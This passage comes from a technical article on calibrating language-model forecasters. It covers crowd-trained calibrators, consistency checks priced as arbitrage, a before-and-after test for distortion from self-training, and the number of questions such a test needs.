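| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.958 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling achieved about four fifths of the improvement in Brier score. Since 83% of the test events did not happen, a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141. The stated forecasts scored worse than this, and the best corrected ones about 11% better. The human forecasts added 0.003, little more than the variation between training runs.

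The new calibrator's advantage was larger on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which were not used for fitting. For Qwen3-32B, it reduced ECE from 0.097 to 0.059, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.148 and isotonic regression to 0.141. Platt scaling may have failed partly because the team fitted the curve to the probability itself instead of its log-odds. In that form, no setting leaves a calibrated forecaster unchanged. Isotonic regression doesn't have this limitation, but it also made calibration worse. A correction fitted to questions where few events happen will tend to lower forecasts, which worsens calibration on questions where more events happen.

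Dai and colleagues also found that the calibrator's variance predicted its errors better than the original model's stated confidence did. This is partly because the variance of a Beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), and the numerator is the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast of m. A test among questions with similar means would show whether the crowd's disagreement helps predict errors beyond this.

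Training on human forecasts can also pass on the crowd's mistakes. To measure this, the team altered the human forecasts used in training while keeping the outcomes correct:

| Change to the human forecasts | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.036 |
| Raised by 10 points | 0.137 | 0.739 | 0.109 |
| Lowered by 10 points | 0.125 | 0.740 | 0.030 |
| Moved halfway to 50% | 0.157 | 0.733 | 0.174 |
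| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.728 | 0.138 |
| Human forecasts not used | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.030 |

Including correct outcomes in training did not cancel the crowd's errors, because the training target is a compromise between the outcomes and the crowd's forecasts. AUROC barely changed, so a developer who tracked only discrimination, which AUROC measures, would have missed the damage. Lowering the forecasts looked harmless mainly because so few of the test events happened. In another run, the team trained the calibrator only on human forecasts, and the Brier score was 0.125. The calibrator was therefore learning largely to agree with the crowd. That works well on questions like these, where the crowd was much better than any model, but it offers no protection against the crowd's errors on topics where the crowd is biased.

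### Checks that need no outcomes

All these corrections need outcomes, which may be months away. Until then, a developer can test whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a model gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. A trader could sell two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans do. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making a profit of at least 20 cents.

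To compare different kinds of contradiction on one scale, the team uses the log score. The trader replaces the model's forecasts with consistent ones and earns the improvement in score. If one of the two parties is certain to win, the trader's best choice is 50% for each, which gains

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.041

whichever party wins. The size of the contradiction is the largest gain that the trader can guarantee. The same method covers other rules of probability, such as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Across the forecasters the team tested, those with smaller contradictions tended to have better Brier scores on resolved questions.

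That correlation makes consistency useful for an early comparison of models, but it doesn't show that making one model more consistent will improve its forecasts, because stronger models may be better at both. Ranking Igoe and colleagues' trained models by consistency would also give the wrong order. The team tested whether the effect of two experimental results shown together matched the sum of their separate effects. The classifier, which had the best Brier score of the trained models, was off by an average factor of about 2.6 in the odds, while the two versions trained with a Brier reward were off by a factor of less than 1.3.

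Enforcing the rules of probability can also fail when the inputs are poor. Murphy had a language model rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier Index of 65.7, worse than the 70.4 achieved when the agent revised its own probability estimate directly.

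Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, like the earlier 0.8 and 0.2 for an event and its opposite. Some consistency checks are also easy to pass. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the test that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and it also satisfies P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Training for consistency alone would leave such errors in place. If three candidates' true chances of winning are 40%, 35% and 25%, forecasts of 70%, 20% and 10% still add up to 100%, so the penalty is zero and training doesn't correct them. If the model began with 70%, 30% and 20%, training would remove the excess 20 points, but it could take them from any of the three forecasts. Even if self-training removes the contradictions, a developer still needs to compare the forecasts with outcomes to find out whether they improved.

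### A before-and-after test for distortion

The design below combines methods from the studies above but is not a published protocol. It compares a model with copies of itself that received the same training on different labels.

| Version | Training labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Starting point |
| Self-trained | The model's own forecasts, votes or grades | Measures the effect of the method under test |
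| Outcome-trained | Real outcomes | Measures what the same training achieves with information from the world |
| Shuffled | Real outcomes, reassigned at random among the questions | Measures the effect of training and the base rate alone |

The trained versions should share the same questions, evidence, number of steps and scoring rule. Shuffling the outcomes keeps the base rate but breaks the link between each question and its answer, so a model trained on shuffled outcomes can learn how often events happen but not which ones. That may be enough to improve calibration, so comparing only with the original model could overstate the benefit of training on real outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' random-label control served a similar purpose.

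All four versions then forecast the same new questions, which must open and resolve after the last date covered by any training data. They should read the same saved articles, since a version that searches differently would change two things at once. The evaluator records the change in Brier score on each question, along with the changes in slope and AUROC over the whole set. The combination helps to identify what happened:

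| Change from the original model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Worse Brier score, lower slope, same AUROC | Forecasts became too extreme, and a new correction can repair them |
| Worse Brier score, lower AUROC | Training lost information that no correction can restore |
| Better Brier score, same AUROC, similar gain in the shuffled version | The model learned the base rate |
| Better Brier score, higher AUROC than the shuffled version | The model learned to tell events apart |
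| No change, but worse than the outcome-trained version | Self-training preserved errors that outcomes could have corrected |

A second comparison should give each version its own correction, fitted on earlier resolved questions outside the training set. Igoe and colleagues' results show why both sides of a comparison need correcting. Rescaled GPT-5.6 Sol looked better calibrated than the unscaled classifier, with an error of 0.024 against 0.066, but the difference disappeared once the classifier was rescaled too. Label-free entropy matching could replace the fitted correction until outcomes are known, but only if training has not changed the model's accuracy.

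### How many questions the test needs

Let d be the smallest average difference in Brier score worth detecting, and s the standard deviation of the differences on single questions. For an 80% chance of detecting d at the 5% significance level, the number of independent questions is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

With d = 0.01 and s = 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 100, or about 780 questions.

A realistic distortion could produce these values. If training moves a calibrated forecast near 50% by 10 percentage points, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.1² = 0.01. On any one question, the score rises or falls by about 0.1, depending on the outcome. A distortion of 5 points would worsen the expected score by only 0.0025 and take about 3,100 questions to detect.

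The calculation assumes that both versions answer the same questions. If they answered separate sets, chance differences in question difficulty would obscure the difference between the versions. Single-question Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 for a calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly, so each version would need more than 6,000 questions. Murphy estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in scores. If pairing removed only that share, s would be about 0.17 and the test would need roughly 2,400 questions. A pilot with about 100 resolved questions would give a better estimate of s.

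The questions also have to be independent. Murphy's test had 791 outcomes, but they came from 355 distinct questions, many of them scored at several dates. If each event supplies three questions whose differences have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises from about 780 to 1,250.

A test set large enough to detect a change in the Brier score may be too small to detect one in AUROC. With 780 questions split evenly between yes and no, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.017. Scoring both versions of the model on the same questions reduces the error of the difference, but a fall of 0.01 could still go unnoticed. The evaluator should name one main comparison in advance, such as the Brier score of the self-trained version against that of the original, to avoid picking whichever result looks most striking.

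Training results also vary from run to run, as Turtel and colleagues' repeated runs showed. Adding test questions can't average out this variation, so each version needs to be trained several times. A difference that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the labels.
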